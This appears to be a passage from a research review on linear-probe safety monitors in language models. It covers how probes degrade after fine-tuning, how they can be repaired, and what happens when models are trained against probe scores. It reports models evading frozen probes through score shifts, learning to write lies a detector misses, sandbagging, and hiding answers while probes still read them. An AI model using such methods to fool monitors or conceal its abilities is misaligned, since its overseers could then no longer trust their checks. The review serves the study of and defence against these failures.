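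Refitting doesn't always work so well. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward, using a probe for information in the model's context rather than for a safety property. The frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. The remaining loss doesn't necessarily mean the information was erased, but a developer who refits the same kind of probe at the same layer would still have a worse monitor.

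### Repairing a probe without labels

Duan also repaired stale probes with label-free realignment, which translates the updated model's activations back into the form the old probe was trained on.

It starts with a set of prompts that nobody needs to label. The developer runs each prompt through both the base model and the updated model and saves the activation at the same layer and token. This gives pairs of vectors, h from the base model and h′ from the updated one. The developer then fits a matrix A that brings each Ah′ as close as possible to its partner h. Duan fitted one such matrix for each combination of model, update and layer, on prompts kept apart from the test examples. From then on, the monitor applies A to every new activation before scoring it:

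s = w·(Ah′) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + b

As the right-hand side shows, the repair adds no computation at run time, because the developer can calculate Aᵀw once and use it as the new probe. In the earlier 90° rotation example, the harmful messages moved from (2, 0) to (0, 2) and the probe read only the first coordinate. A matrix that swaps the two coordinates sends these messages back to (2, 0), and the repaired probe reads the second coordinate, just as a refitted one would.

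Duan tested realignment on 216 cells covering three of the updates. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the results were much better than it required. The privacy probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC, recovered to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 on the base model. The harmfulness probes recovered to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951.

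Matching the pairs by prompt matters. Duan tested two control maps: a random rotation, and a map fitted to shuffled pairs, in which each updated activation was paired with one from a different prompt. Both made the probes far worse than leaving them unchanged.

Realignment requires access to the updated model's activations and either the base model or saved activations from it. For monitors of prompts, it may also save little labelling. A prompt that was harmful before the update is still harmful afterwards, so a developer who kept the original training set can run it through the updated model and refit the probe with the old labels. Realignment is most useful to someone who has the probe but not its training data.

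Even a perfect map would only reproduce the scores that the base model's activations would have received. This is useful for judging whether a prompt is harmful, but less helpful for judging whether the updated model is deceiving its user, because the base model might have answered honestly.

Realignment may not fix the threshold either. Duan's paper doesn't specify how it fitted A, so Shire and Kim tried two methods on 27 model updates and test sets, including nine LoRA runs. AUC stayed high, although their frozen probes had lost little AUC before realignment. But at the old threshold, the false-positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with the more flexible map, and in 13 with a map restricted to rotations and reflections. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts was much simpler and, in the nine cases where they report it, brought the average rate to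 between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Shire and Kim also describe a concurrent study of two other models, in which label-free alignment closed much of the gap between frozen and refitted probes but sometimes levelled off below the refitted probe or did worse than no repair. Duan's perfect record therefore probably won't hold everywhere.

### Predicting which monitors will fail

A developer with many monitors may want to know which to check first after an update. Duan trained statistical models to predict the change in AUC from information available before testing the updated model. The inputs included the monitor, the layer, the type of update, the probe's accuracy on the base model and how far apart the two classes lie in the base model's activations.

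Duan scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of damage is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the true order, and compared the learned predictor with lookup tables of average results from similar cells. When Duan held out one update at a time, the predictor scored 0.72 and the best table 0.63. Holding out a family of updates gave 0.72 and 0.58, and holding out a monitor gave 0.67 and 0.62. For a new model, the predictor hardly improved on the table (0.67 and 0.64), but the study had only two models, so the predictor had little to learn from.

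The ranking could still save work. If a developer can recheck only 30% of the cells, following the predicted order catches up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives Duan tried. But most of the predictive power comes from knowing the model, monitor, update and layer. Those inputs alone gave a correlation of 0.67, and adding all the other measurements raised it to 0.70.

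Some of the tests were also easier than they look. When Duan held out the merged adapters, the predictor could still learn from the unmerged ones, which damaged almost exactly the same cells. The results may therefore overstate how well the predictor handles unfamiliar updates. Duan recommends using it only to decide what to test first.

### Cases where probes transferred

Other researchers have found little damage to probes after much larger changes to a model than a rank-16 adapter makes. In the clearest case, Tsatsos took frozen probes from four base models and applied them to the models' successors. DeepSeek had distilled half of those successors by fine-tuning them on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 reasoning model. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, AUC fell by at most 0.011 among the distilled models. On a second set of prompts, from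 sources not used to train the probes, AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

These probes were trained on only 450 prompts, and the uncertainty allows a loss of up to about 0.045. Their starting AUCs on the second set were also modest, from 0.67 to 0.84, so a probe could transfer perfectly and still be a poor monitor.

*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) reports that linear probes trained on a base model "sometimes" transfer to its chat version. Shrivastava and Holtzman asked base models for numbers that chat models usually refuse to give, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation, and trained probes to predict the answers from activations on a neutral sentence naming the occupation. They applied these probes to the chat versions and compared the predictions with the answers the chat models gave when jailbroken. On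 many questions about countries and occupations, the base-model probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat model. They did much worse in some other cases, especially for political figures and invented names, though probes trained on the chat model often did poorly there too.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using probes that distinguish human-written German texts from AI-generated ones. Probes that averaged over the text's tokens transferred with little loss at every depth, but those that read the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, transferred with large losses in the upper third of the layers.

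Laubrock measured the loss in d′, the distance between the two classes' average scores in units of their spread. At the last token, the average loss in the upper layers was between 0.7 and 1.9, depending on the texts. For a probe that starts at a d′ of 3, this would lower the AUC from 0.98 to between 0.95 and 0.78. Refitted probes at the last token did much better than transferred ones, but in four of the six model families they too were less accurate on at least one set of texts after post-training, so drift does not explain all of the loss.

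### Training one probe on many fine-tunes

A company that sells fine-tuning through an API keeps the weights, so it can put its own probe on every customer's model. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests a probe for this setting. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with rank-8 adapters on harmless and malicious datasets. They trained one linear probe on the combined activations of eight of these models, then tested it on models not used in its training.

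Accuracy was between 99.6% and 100% on three new harmless fine-tunes, and 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% on three new malicious ones. The paper describes the false-positive rates as "low to moderate". At every false-positive rate compared, the probe caught more harmful requests than the alternatives, which included a separate frontier model that read the text.

The probe was trained on data from eight fine-tuned models, so this result isn't evidence that a frozen base-model probe survives fine-tuning. It does suggest that training on several fine-tunes could keep a probe from going stale, since a direction that works on eight is more likely to work on a ninth. The breadth of the training data mattered, because a probe trained without any examples from malicious fine-tunes was much worse at detecting harmful requests to such models.

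The test may have been too easy, though. In the training procedure the paper describes, the harmful examples come from malicious fine-tunes and the harmless ones from benign fine-tunes, so the probe could score well partly by detecting the kind of model it was reading, or the unusual form of the requests. The researchers also found about 100 independent directions that each separated the two classes almost perfectly. They take this as a sign that harmfulness occupies many dimensions, but one would also expect it if the classes differed in several other ways. They did not test attackers who adapt to the probe.

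### Why do the results disagree?

The studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why their results differ:

| Study | Update | What the probe detects | Tokens it reads | Effect on the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | LoRA or QLoRA on chat models | Personal information | Last | Big drop in at least 82% of cells |
| Duan | The same | Unsafe requests (XSTest) | Last | Big drop in at most 12% of cells |
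| Tsatsos | Distillation or chat training of base models | Unsafe requests (XSTest) | Average of the last eight | AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 |
| Shire and Kim | LoRA on a base model | Harmful requests | Average of all | No big drop in nine runs |
| Laubrock | Full post-training of base models | AI-written text | Average of the text | Small loss |
| Laubrock | The same | AI-written text | Last | Large loss in upper layers |

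The choice of metric can't explain the split in results, since Duan, Tsatsos, and Shire and Kim all report AUC. But it does make the favourable results look better than they would in deployment. A shift in the scores can change the decisions of a deployed monitor that keeps its old threshold, but it doesn't affect AUC or the correlation that Shrivastava and Holtzman used. Laubrock rescaled each model's activations separately, which removes a shift before the probe is applied.

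None of Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs made the average probe stale by Duan's criteria, but after 25 steps of training on safety data, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target. Tsatsos found a similar problem with harmless prompts that sound harmful. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.94 for frozen probes after fine-tuning on a few samples. At the old threshold, however, the average of their accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts was only 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts raised that average to 0.71 but made some probes worse.

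The studies disagree partly because their monitors had different tasks. Duan's refusal monitor and Tsatsos's probes used the same XSTest prompts, and both studies found them robust. Duan's overall failure rate is high largely because of the privacy monitor, which accounts for 360 of the 768 big drops and has no counterpart in the other studies. However, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that XSTest probes became clearly stale after short training on refusals. The damage was much smaller when the probes read how similar each activation was to those of a fixed set of reference prompts, instead of the activation itself. On Qwen2.5-7B, these similarity-based probes lost at most 1.2 points on average.

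The task also can't explain why the two studies disagree about harmful requests. Both used rank-16 adapters, but at least half of Duan's fine-tuned harmfulness cells had a big drop, while none of Shire and Kim's nine runs did. Shire and Kim chose the best layer for each probe, whereas Duan averaged over six layers. This difference probably isn't the main reason, because when Shire and Kim checked many layers across several full model releases, only 2 of 156 cases had a big drop.

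The amount of training doesn't seem to determine how much damage fine-tuning does, either. Distillation on 800,000 samples did less damage to Tsatsos's probes than a small adapter did to many of Duan's. The content of the training data appears to matter more. With the same number of steps, Shire and Kim's safety data raised the worst layer's false-positive rate to 21 times its target, while general instructions raised it to only 1.6 times. The damage also didn't grow steadily with training. After 100 steps on the safety data, the worst layer's rate was 10 times its target, about half the figure at 25 steps.

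Token position is the best-supported explanation for the rest, because Laubrock compared positions within the same models and on the same texts. Laubrock also made this comparison with rank-16 LoRA adapters trained on the base model OLMo 2 7B. For probes that read the text itself, d′ fell by 0.02 or less in all but one case, where it fell by 0.15. At the last token, the result depended on the training data. An adapter trained on 20,000 ordinary conversations lowered the probe's d′ by 0.22 on newspaper texts in the upper layers. Adding about 2,000 examples that taught the model to judge who wrote a text increased the drop to 2.09, enough to lower a probe's AUC from 0.98 to about 0.74. Even examples with random labels increased it to 0.86. Probes refitted at the last token still worked about as well as before.

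This fits Duan's results fairly well. Duan's probes read the last token of a prompt in chat format, where the model is about to start its answer, and two of the three adapters taught the model to answer unsafe or private material differently. Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt, where most tokens have little to do with the answer. But Duan's refusal monitor also read the last token and mostly kept working. Laubrock's probes detected AI-written text, so the finding may not apply to safety probes.

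If it does, developers could make their monitors more durable by reading activations over the user's words instead of at the point where the answer begins. Google DeepMind found that averaging over the whole prompt misses short attacks in long prompts, but averaging within short windows and keeping the highest score might avoid both problems.

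## What happens when a model is trained on a probe's score?

The fine-tuning experiments so far were not designed to change a probe's score, but a developer might train a model to do this to remove a bad behaviour. If a probe gives dishonest answers high scores, training the model towards low scores might make it more honest. This would be most useful for behaviours that are hard to spot in the text, because people who rate answers by reading them may reward convincing lies. But the training could also produce evasion, in which the scores fall while the model goes on lying. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being useful once people make it a target.

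### The training loop

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, ran the most direct test of this idea. They needed models with a behaviour to remove, so they used two that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never had safeguards, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had removed. For dishonesty, they used Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers.

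For harmfulness, they first fitted a probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset, giving every token the label of the answer it came from. The probe read the residual stream at layer 19, and a score above zero meant "harmful". They then repeated the following steps up to 50 times:

1. The current model answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts.
2. The probe scores the activation at every token of those answers.
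3. The training algorithm adjusts a rank-64 LoRA adapter so that the scores fall, while a penalty discourages drift from the base model.
4. The researchers either leave the probe frozen or update it to fit the changed model.

The quantity that training minimises is

loss = average of max(0, 1 + s) + β × drift

where s is a token's score. A token that scores 0.8 adds 1.8 to the sum behind the average, one that scores −0.4 adds 0.6, and one at −1 or below adds nothing. The probe part of the loss therefore reaches zero when every token is safely on the harmless side. The drift term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions have moved from the base model's, and β sets its weight. Without this term, a model could satisfy the probe by losing the ability to write sensible text.

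To update the probe, Libon and colleagues ran the original 1,500 labelled answers through the changed model and trained the probe further on the new activations. They also tried discarding the probe and fitting a new one after every step, which worked about as well. They tested both single linear probes and a set of 16 non-linear probes that flags a token if any of the 16 does.

### Frozen and updated probes

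With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero but the models went on helping with harmful requests. Libon and colleagues measured this with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that scores an answer from 0 (no use to someone with harmful aims) to 1 (fully usable). On 100 test prompts, the average stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. Updated probes brought it down much further. The table gives the scores on 40 other prompts, which the researchers hadn't used to decide when to stop training:

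| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Updated set of 16 non-linear probes | 0.01 | 0.05 |

For comparison, the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scored 0.09.

The frozen probe failed because of a common shift, the simplest of the changes described earlier. During training, the average scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together until both were below zero. New linear probes fitted to the trained models still separated the two groups well, with an AUC of 0.88 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama, almost the same as before training.

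Updating the probe after each training step prevents this evasion. The updated probe again separates the labelled harmful answers from the labelled harmless ones, so shifting all activations in the same direction gains nothing. The model's own answers have to produce activations like those of harmless text, and the most reliable way to do that is probably to write harmless text. The representation kept moving during training, since the updated probes turned by up to about 90°, but this time the model's behaviour changed too.

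Libon and colleagues also found that honesty improved on the MASK benchmark, in which a model is first asked what it believes and then pressured to say something else. Before training, Qwen3-14B avoided contradicting its stated belief in 47% of cases. This rose to 63% after training with an updated linear probe, 70% with the 16 non-linear probes and 75% with a set of linear ones. In one test, a user demands an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model wrote it, with invented whistleblowers, while the trained model replied that the fossil evidence is overwhelming.

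The true gain is probably somewhat smaller, because the test had only 100 prompts and the researchers used those same prompts to choose the best of up to 30 checkpoints. The differences between the three kinds of probe are too small to rank them confidently. All the reported honesty results come from updated probes, so frozen and updated probes can be compared only on harmfulness.

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, appears to be an earlier version of the harmfulness half of this study, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. It uses the same kinds of starting model and the same three ways of handling the probe, and it describes the same shift past the frozen boundary.

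### What the models wrote instead

A low StrongREJECT score means only that an answer would not help someone with harmful aims. A developer would want the model to refuse explicitly, but at most 1% of answers did so at the checkpoints chosen for updated probes. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained only placeholders.

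A large share of the answers, particularly from Mistral, were incoherent. One answer to a request for a strategy to fake customer reviews consisted mostly of the numbers from 1 to 61. These failures follow from the objective, which penalises certain activations but doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. Answers after the honesty training stayed coherent and on topic.

The damage on harmless requests was modest. The models refused at most 6% of safe prompts that sound dangerous. The researchers considered only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the base model's average score on three tests of general ability, but individual scores could fall further, as when Llama's score for following instructions fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

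The trained models also withstood two standard jailbreaks. The Llama model trained with 16 non-linear probes scored 0.07 under both, while the original Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.10 under one and 0.59 under the other. But neither attack was adapted to the defence, and Libon and colleagues note that other researchers have bypassed similar defences with attacks designed to do so.

Libon and colleagues found a more serious weakness when they fine-tuned the trained Llama models again on 400 harmless conversations. The score of the model trained with 16 updated non-linear probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, which erased almost all of the added safety. The same fine-tuning barely affected the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose score rose from 0.11 to 0.12. They suggest, but did not test, that further training easily overrides a small update merged into a model that was unsafe to begin with. Someone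 who downloads a model trained this way and fine-tunes it on a harmless task could remove its safety without meaning to.

### Can a monitor still read the behaviour?

Libon and colleagues also checked whether their method made the models harder to monitor afterwards. They fitted new linear probes to the models trained with updated probes. For harmfulness, the new probes had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two base models. For dishonesty, they had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Linear probes could therefore still read the information after the models had been trained against non-linear probes.

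In the main test, the probes classified answers from existing datasets. The result therefore shows that the trained model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text when it processes text it didn't write. This ability is what matters for monitoring prompts. The operator of a deception monitor, however, needs to know whether a probe would detect the trained model's own lies, and high accuracy on other models' lies is only indirect evidence of that.

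The dishonesty probes were also much weaker on MASK, the benchmark that measured the gain in honesty. Probes fitted to the other dataset had an AUC on MASK of 0.73 with the base model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training. Training reduced their accuracy only slightly, but it was already too low for an operator to rely on. Training with such probes still raised honesty on MASK, so a probe may provide a useful training signal on examples it classifies well even if it is a poor monitor on other data.

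### Two ways to lower a score

The contrast between frozen and updated probes is one part of a more general problem. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the effects that training on a score can have. In simplified form, suppose a model gives answer y with probability p(y) and the probe gives that answer the score s(y). The average score is the sum of p(y)s(y) over all answers, and a small training step changes it by approximately

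Δ(average score) = sum of Δp(y)·s(y) + sum of p(y)·Δs(y)

The first sum is the effect of writing different answers. The second is the effect of changing the activations, so that the same answers get different scores.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 60% of cases and a harmless answer in the rest, and the probe scores these answers 2 and 0. The average score is 1.2. Training can reduce this to 0.6 either by making the harmful answer half as common or by lowering that answer's score to 1 without changing the model's behaviour.

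Libon and colleagues let the training algorithm adjust the activations directly to lower the probe's score, which allows the second kind of change. A developer can avoid this by using the score only as a reward in reinforcement learning. Training then makes low-scoring answers more likely, but doesn't directly adjust the activations behind a given answer to lower its score. The activations still change as the weights do, so the probe may become less accurate. To rule out the second kind of change entirely, the developer can keep a copy of the original model and apply the probe to that copy's activations as it reads the new model's answers. The score of a given text then doesn't depend on the new model's activations.

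Fel and colleagues tested this last arrangement, with rewards from a frozen copy of the model, on the harmfulness task that Libon and colleagues had used. The resulting models were less harmful than models of the same general ability trained with the updated probes they tried, and the behaviour remained easier to monitor. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because that experiment froze only the probe's formula. The probe read activations from the model being trained, and training could change them.

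In a separate experiment on reward hacking (getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in a task instead of solving it), Fel and colleagues found that training through the probe's score badly damaged the original probe's ability to detect hacking, even when the hacking stopped. A refitted linear probe worked. When training did not pass through the score, the original probe remained largely reliable. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that develops methods of this kind, so independent replication would be particularly useful.

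Refitting a linear probe doesn't always recover information that training has hidden from it. In an image classifier, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed the linear trace of a picture's background at one layer while the whole network continued to train. At that layer, a refitted linear probe had an AUC of only 0.59, while a non-linear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could read the background again. The researchers used a standard erasure method, not a probe's score, and the network was far smaller than a language model. But the result shows that training can hide information from linear probes at one layer while the network can still use it.

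Fel and colleagues also describe a gentler objective, which penalises how much the model's output depends on a direction rather than how far activations lie along it. They applied this to sycophancy, measured as how often a model abandons an answer when the user objects. In the open-weight model OLMo 3 7B, ordinary training on preferred and rejected answers increased sycophancy, although a language model acting as judge found signs of it in fewer than 1% of the training examples. With the penalty, the model gained nearly all the benefits of the training without the extra sycophancy. The original probe direction's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but an unconstrained linear probe still separated the two kinds of answer perfectly. The penalty allows the model to keep representing a concept, so training is less likely to move the representation.

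### Letting a probe choose the training examples

A developer can use the probe less directly, only to choose training examples. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, did this with LoRA on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic internet comments. A probe picked the least and most toxic of the five, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model to favour the least toxic reply over the most toxic. For comparison, they repeated the process with an ordinary toxicity classifier, which reads only the text, in place of the probe.

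Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic. Afterwards, Wehner and Fritz tested two held-out probes, which they had fitted to the base model but not used in training, and two refitted ones:

| What chose the replies | Toxic replies | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

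Training with the classifier worked slightly better than training with probes, as expected, because toxicity is visible in the text and the same classifier measured the outcome. Surprisingly, training with probes damaged monitoring less than training without them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer replies with low probe scores encourages the model to preserve whatever the probes read.

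There are reasons to doubt this. The model wrote all the replies before training began, so neither the probe nor the classifier could reward a change in activations. That explains why the probes weren't evaded, but not why the classifier should do more harm. The results also come from a single run, with toxicity measured on 100 prompts. After training with the classifier, the refitted probes did worse than the held-out ones, although a probe fitted to the changed model should normally do at least as well. There may have been too few toxic replies to fit or test the probes properly.

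The case for using ten probes is weak for the same reason. Using ten raised the AUC of the held-out probes from 0.938 to 0.994 but didn't reduce the number of toxic replies. Wehner and Fritz conclude that a developer who can refit a probe after training has little need for an ensemble.

Wehner and Fritz also used a frozen probe's score as a penalty while the model learned to imitate toxic comments. Toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. The AUC of the probe used in training was 0.942 with the penalty and 0.974 without it, and refitted probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think the scores fell but toxic replies still mostly scored above harmless ones, so resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy. This is the same kind of shift that Libon and colleagues later found, in a milder form.

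### Honesty or better lies?

Toxicity is an easy test because anyone can see whether the training worked. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a case where raters prefer lies they don't recognise. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI system about rumoured problems with its recommendations, and the system can admit or deny that it showed unsuitable content to children.

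Cundy and Gleave trained a linear probe as a lie detector on 5% of the data and used it to help simulated raters label the rest. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a detected lie −1, so raters chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these preferences in two ways. With DPO, the model learned directly from the fixed pairs of answers. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model wrote several new answers to each question, and training reinforced the ones that a reward model, trained on the same preferences, scored highest.

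The results depended heavily on the training method. The GRPO models lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, but one of them lied in 8% when it caught 95%. DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of answers at any realistic level of detector accuracy, and the share changed gradually with accuracy.

The GRPO models kept lying because they had learned to write the kinds of lie that the detector misses. If the detector catches a share t of all lies, the average lie scores 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points, which exceeds the 1 point for the truth only when t is below one third. When t is 70%, the average lie scores −0.1. A model that had learned only that lying scores higher than the truth would therefore have become honest long before the detector reached 70%.

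The trained model evaded the detector only through the text it wrote. Cundy and Gleave always applied the detector to the original model's activations, as Fel and colleagues later did with a frozen copy. The trained model therefore couldn't lower a given answer's score by changing its own activations, but it could find deceptive answers that the original model didn't represent as lies. Many of the lies that got past the detector still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

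Penalising the model for drifting from an honest reference model also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a very weak one led to about 90% undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, training on fixed examples, keeping the penalty strong, and leaving other monitors out of training so they can be used to check the result. They warn that modern training of reasoning models tends to use ever weaker penalties. At the same detector accuracy, a more accurate reward model generally led to more deception, which suggests better training could make the problem worse.

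All these models used LoRA, and the trained models used an unusually high rank of 512. Cundy and Gleave chose it because lower ranks such as 16 gave inconsistent results in an early stage of training. They don't report how rank affected deception, so these results are weak evidence about whether a typical low-rank adapter would learn to evade a detector as readily.

In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque, Cundy, Gleave and a colleague used a deception probe's score to reduce the model's reward during reinforcement learning. According to Libon and colleagues, this study and the earlier study both found that training on a probe can produce evasion instead of better behaviour, depending on the detector's quality, the training algorithm and the drift penalty's strength. Libon and colleagues don't say in their summary whether the 2026 study used LoRA, though the toxicity study, the lie-detector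 study and their own all did.

### The dispute over training on internals

Many safety researchers think developers shouldn't train on a model's internals at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called this "The Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes the argument that developers should train only on a model's final output and save the tools that read its internals for detecting misbehaviour. According to this argument, training on the tools' readings teaches the model to defeat them, so developers can no longer detect misbehaviour when they most need to.

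Byrnes agrees with this for language models but defends a narrow exception. Byrnes argues that beliefs and desires are separate in the human brain and are learned in different ways. For example, believing that a friend is suffering can trigger an innate negative reward, but the reward doesn't directly change the belief. An AI system built this way might be trained on readings of its beliefs without direct pressure to disguise them. Byrnes later corrected this argument, adding that if such a system stumbled on a form of deception that the monitor missed, the reward would still reinforce it. Cundy and Gleave's models had already done something similar, though they were ordinary language models.

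Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2026 for studying by experiment what happens when a model is trained on a probe's score, and Libon and colleagues agree. The argument is that every training signal is an imperfect stand-in for what a developer wants. Models learn to exploit human ratings too, but developers still use them. Experiments can test whether a probe's score is easier to exploit than a rating, and whether exploiting it also makes other tools unreliable.

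The experiments so far support part of Mowshowitz's warning. When a model is trained on a frozen probe's score, the score can fall while the behaviour continues, so the developer can't then use low scores from that probe as evidence that the model is safe. But Mowshowitz also predicted that the developer would soon lose the ability to see what is going on, and that didn't happen in these language models. Refitted linear probes usually worked nearly as well as before, and in some setups the original probe did too. A ban on all training with internals would also cover methods with very different results. The same lie detector led to mostly honest models under DPO and mostly dishonest ones under GRPO.

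That is a reason to do more research, but a much weaker reason to use these methods on models that people depend on. The largest language models in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and Libon and colleagues trained theirs for at most 50 steps. Continual refitting also adds a risk. When a model evades a frozen probe, a developer can often fit a new one that works. Refitting the probe during training keeps removing the easy ways to evade it, so longer training might eventually produce representations that no linear probe can read. When Libon and colleagues fitted a new probe after every step, some of the later layers became harder to monitor, which may be an early sign of this.

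The researchers also had the labelled examples that refitting requires, because they knew which answers in their datasets were lies and because people can recognise toxic or harmful text. A developer would have no such labels for a deception that nobody has noticed, which is where training on internals could help most. The experiments also started with models that had no history of hiding anything, unlike models trained to conceal things. A harder test would start with a model whose lies human raters can't recognise, train it against one set of probes, and ask auditors who have never seen those probes to find the lies that remain.

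## Does a model fine-tuned to conceal something also hide it internally?

A model can conceal what it knows by writing a wrong answer, but a probe may still be able to read the right one from its activations. Training a model to write wrong answers doesn't necessarily hide the right ones from the probe. This matters most for sandbagging, in which a model answers worse than it can, for example on a test of whether it could help someone build a weapon. A developer who trusts the low score may release a dangerous model.

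A model's answers alone may not reveal that it is hiding something, because a model that hides an answer can write the same thing as one that never learned it or one from which the developer removed it.

### A recognition test

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tries to tell these cases apart with the concealed information test, a method from criminal investigation. An examiner presents a suspect with the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. If the thief took a watch, the examiner might mention a watch, a ring, a camera and a phone. An innocent suspect should respond similarly to all four, but a guilty one tends to respond more strongly to the watch, even while denying everything.

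Dingeto's version uses multiple-choice questions. The model receives a question with all its options, and a probe reads the residual stream at the last token of each option. To find the probe's direction, one takes questions that the model answers correctly when it is under no pressure to hide anything. For each question, one subtracts the average activation at the decoys from the activation at the correct option, and then averages these differences over all the questions:

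w = average of (h at the correct option − average h at the decoys)

Each option in a new question gets the score w·h, and the highest-scoring option counts as the one the model recognises. Fitting the direction on ten questions worked about as well as fitting it on 160.

To flag concealment, the test compares the recognised answer with the one the model gave:

gap = highest score − score of the given answer

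Suppose options A to D score 0.4, 2.1, 0.3 and −0.2, and the model answers C. B scores highest, and the gap between B and C is 2.1 − 0.3 = 1.8. If the model had answered B, the gap would be zero. On a question the model can't answer, the four scores should be close together, so even a wrong answer should leave only a small gap.

Comparing options within a question also protects the test from shifts that affect every option equally, which can disable a monitor with a fixed threshold. If an update adds the same vector to the activations at every option, all four scores move by the same amount, so their order and the gaps between them stay the same.

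### Concealed answers stay readable

Dingeto trained a LoRA adapter that made Gemma-2-9B answer general-knowledge questions correctly when a trigger appeared in the prompt and wrongly when it didn't. On questions the model knew but answered wrongly, a probe picked the correct option with 0.85 accuracy, compared with 0.30 on questions the model didn't know. The 0.30 figure is a better baseline than the 0.25 expected from random guessing among four options, because it includes any help the probe gets from the wording of the options.

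A probe fitted on the base checkpoint's honest answers and applied unchanged to the sandbagger did almost as well, picking the concealed answer with an accuracy of 0.82. The probe still worked even though the adapter had changed what the model wrote. Shrivastava and Holtzman's probes had similarly recovered many of the facts that chat models refuse to give.

The probe also worked on two model organisms that other researchers had built from Gemma-2-9B. One is password-locked, so it performs badly unless the prompt contains a password. The other went through circuit breaking, a safety method that trains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing. The probe's accuracy was 0.93 on the first and 0.90 on the second, compared with a baseline near 0.30 for both.

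The probe did less well on a sandbagger that Dingeto trained to imitate a weaker model. Its accuracy on the concealed answers was 0.63 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.74), against a baseline of 0.34. This organism is meant to be the more natural of the two, so the figures above 0.8 may overstate how well the probe would do on sandbagging that nobody has planted in so simple a form. Most of the organisms also come from a single training run.

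Models that were only told to answer wrongly provide some evidence of where the hiding takes place. Across eight such models from five families, the probe's accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.87. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy was near the baseline in the early layers, rose to 0.85 at layer 24 of 43, and fell back towards the baseline in the last layers. The model seems to compute the right answer in the middle layers and switch to the wrong one later, so a probe placed close to the output would miss most of the signal.

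A probe can also score well on a test like this without reading any hidden knowledge. If a question has two options and the model always lies, a probe can detect the answer the model is about to write and pick the other. An ordinary probe scored 0.985 this way, but it fell to chance when Dingeto fitted it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. The recognition probe passed the same check. Using four options also helps, because knowing the model's wrong answer then rules out only one of them. A high score for a lie-detecting probe means little without a check of this kind.

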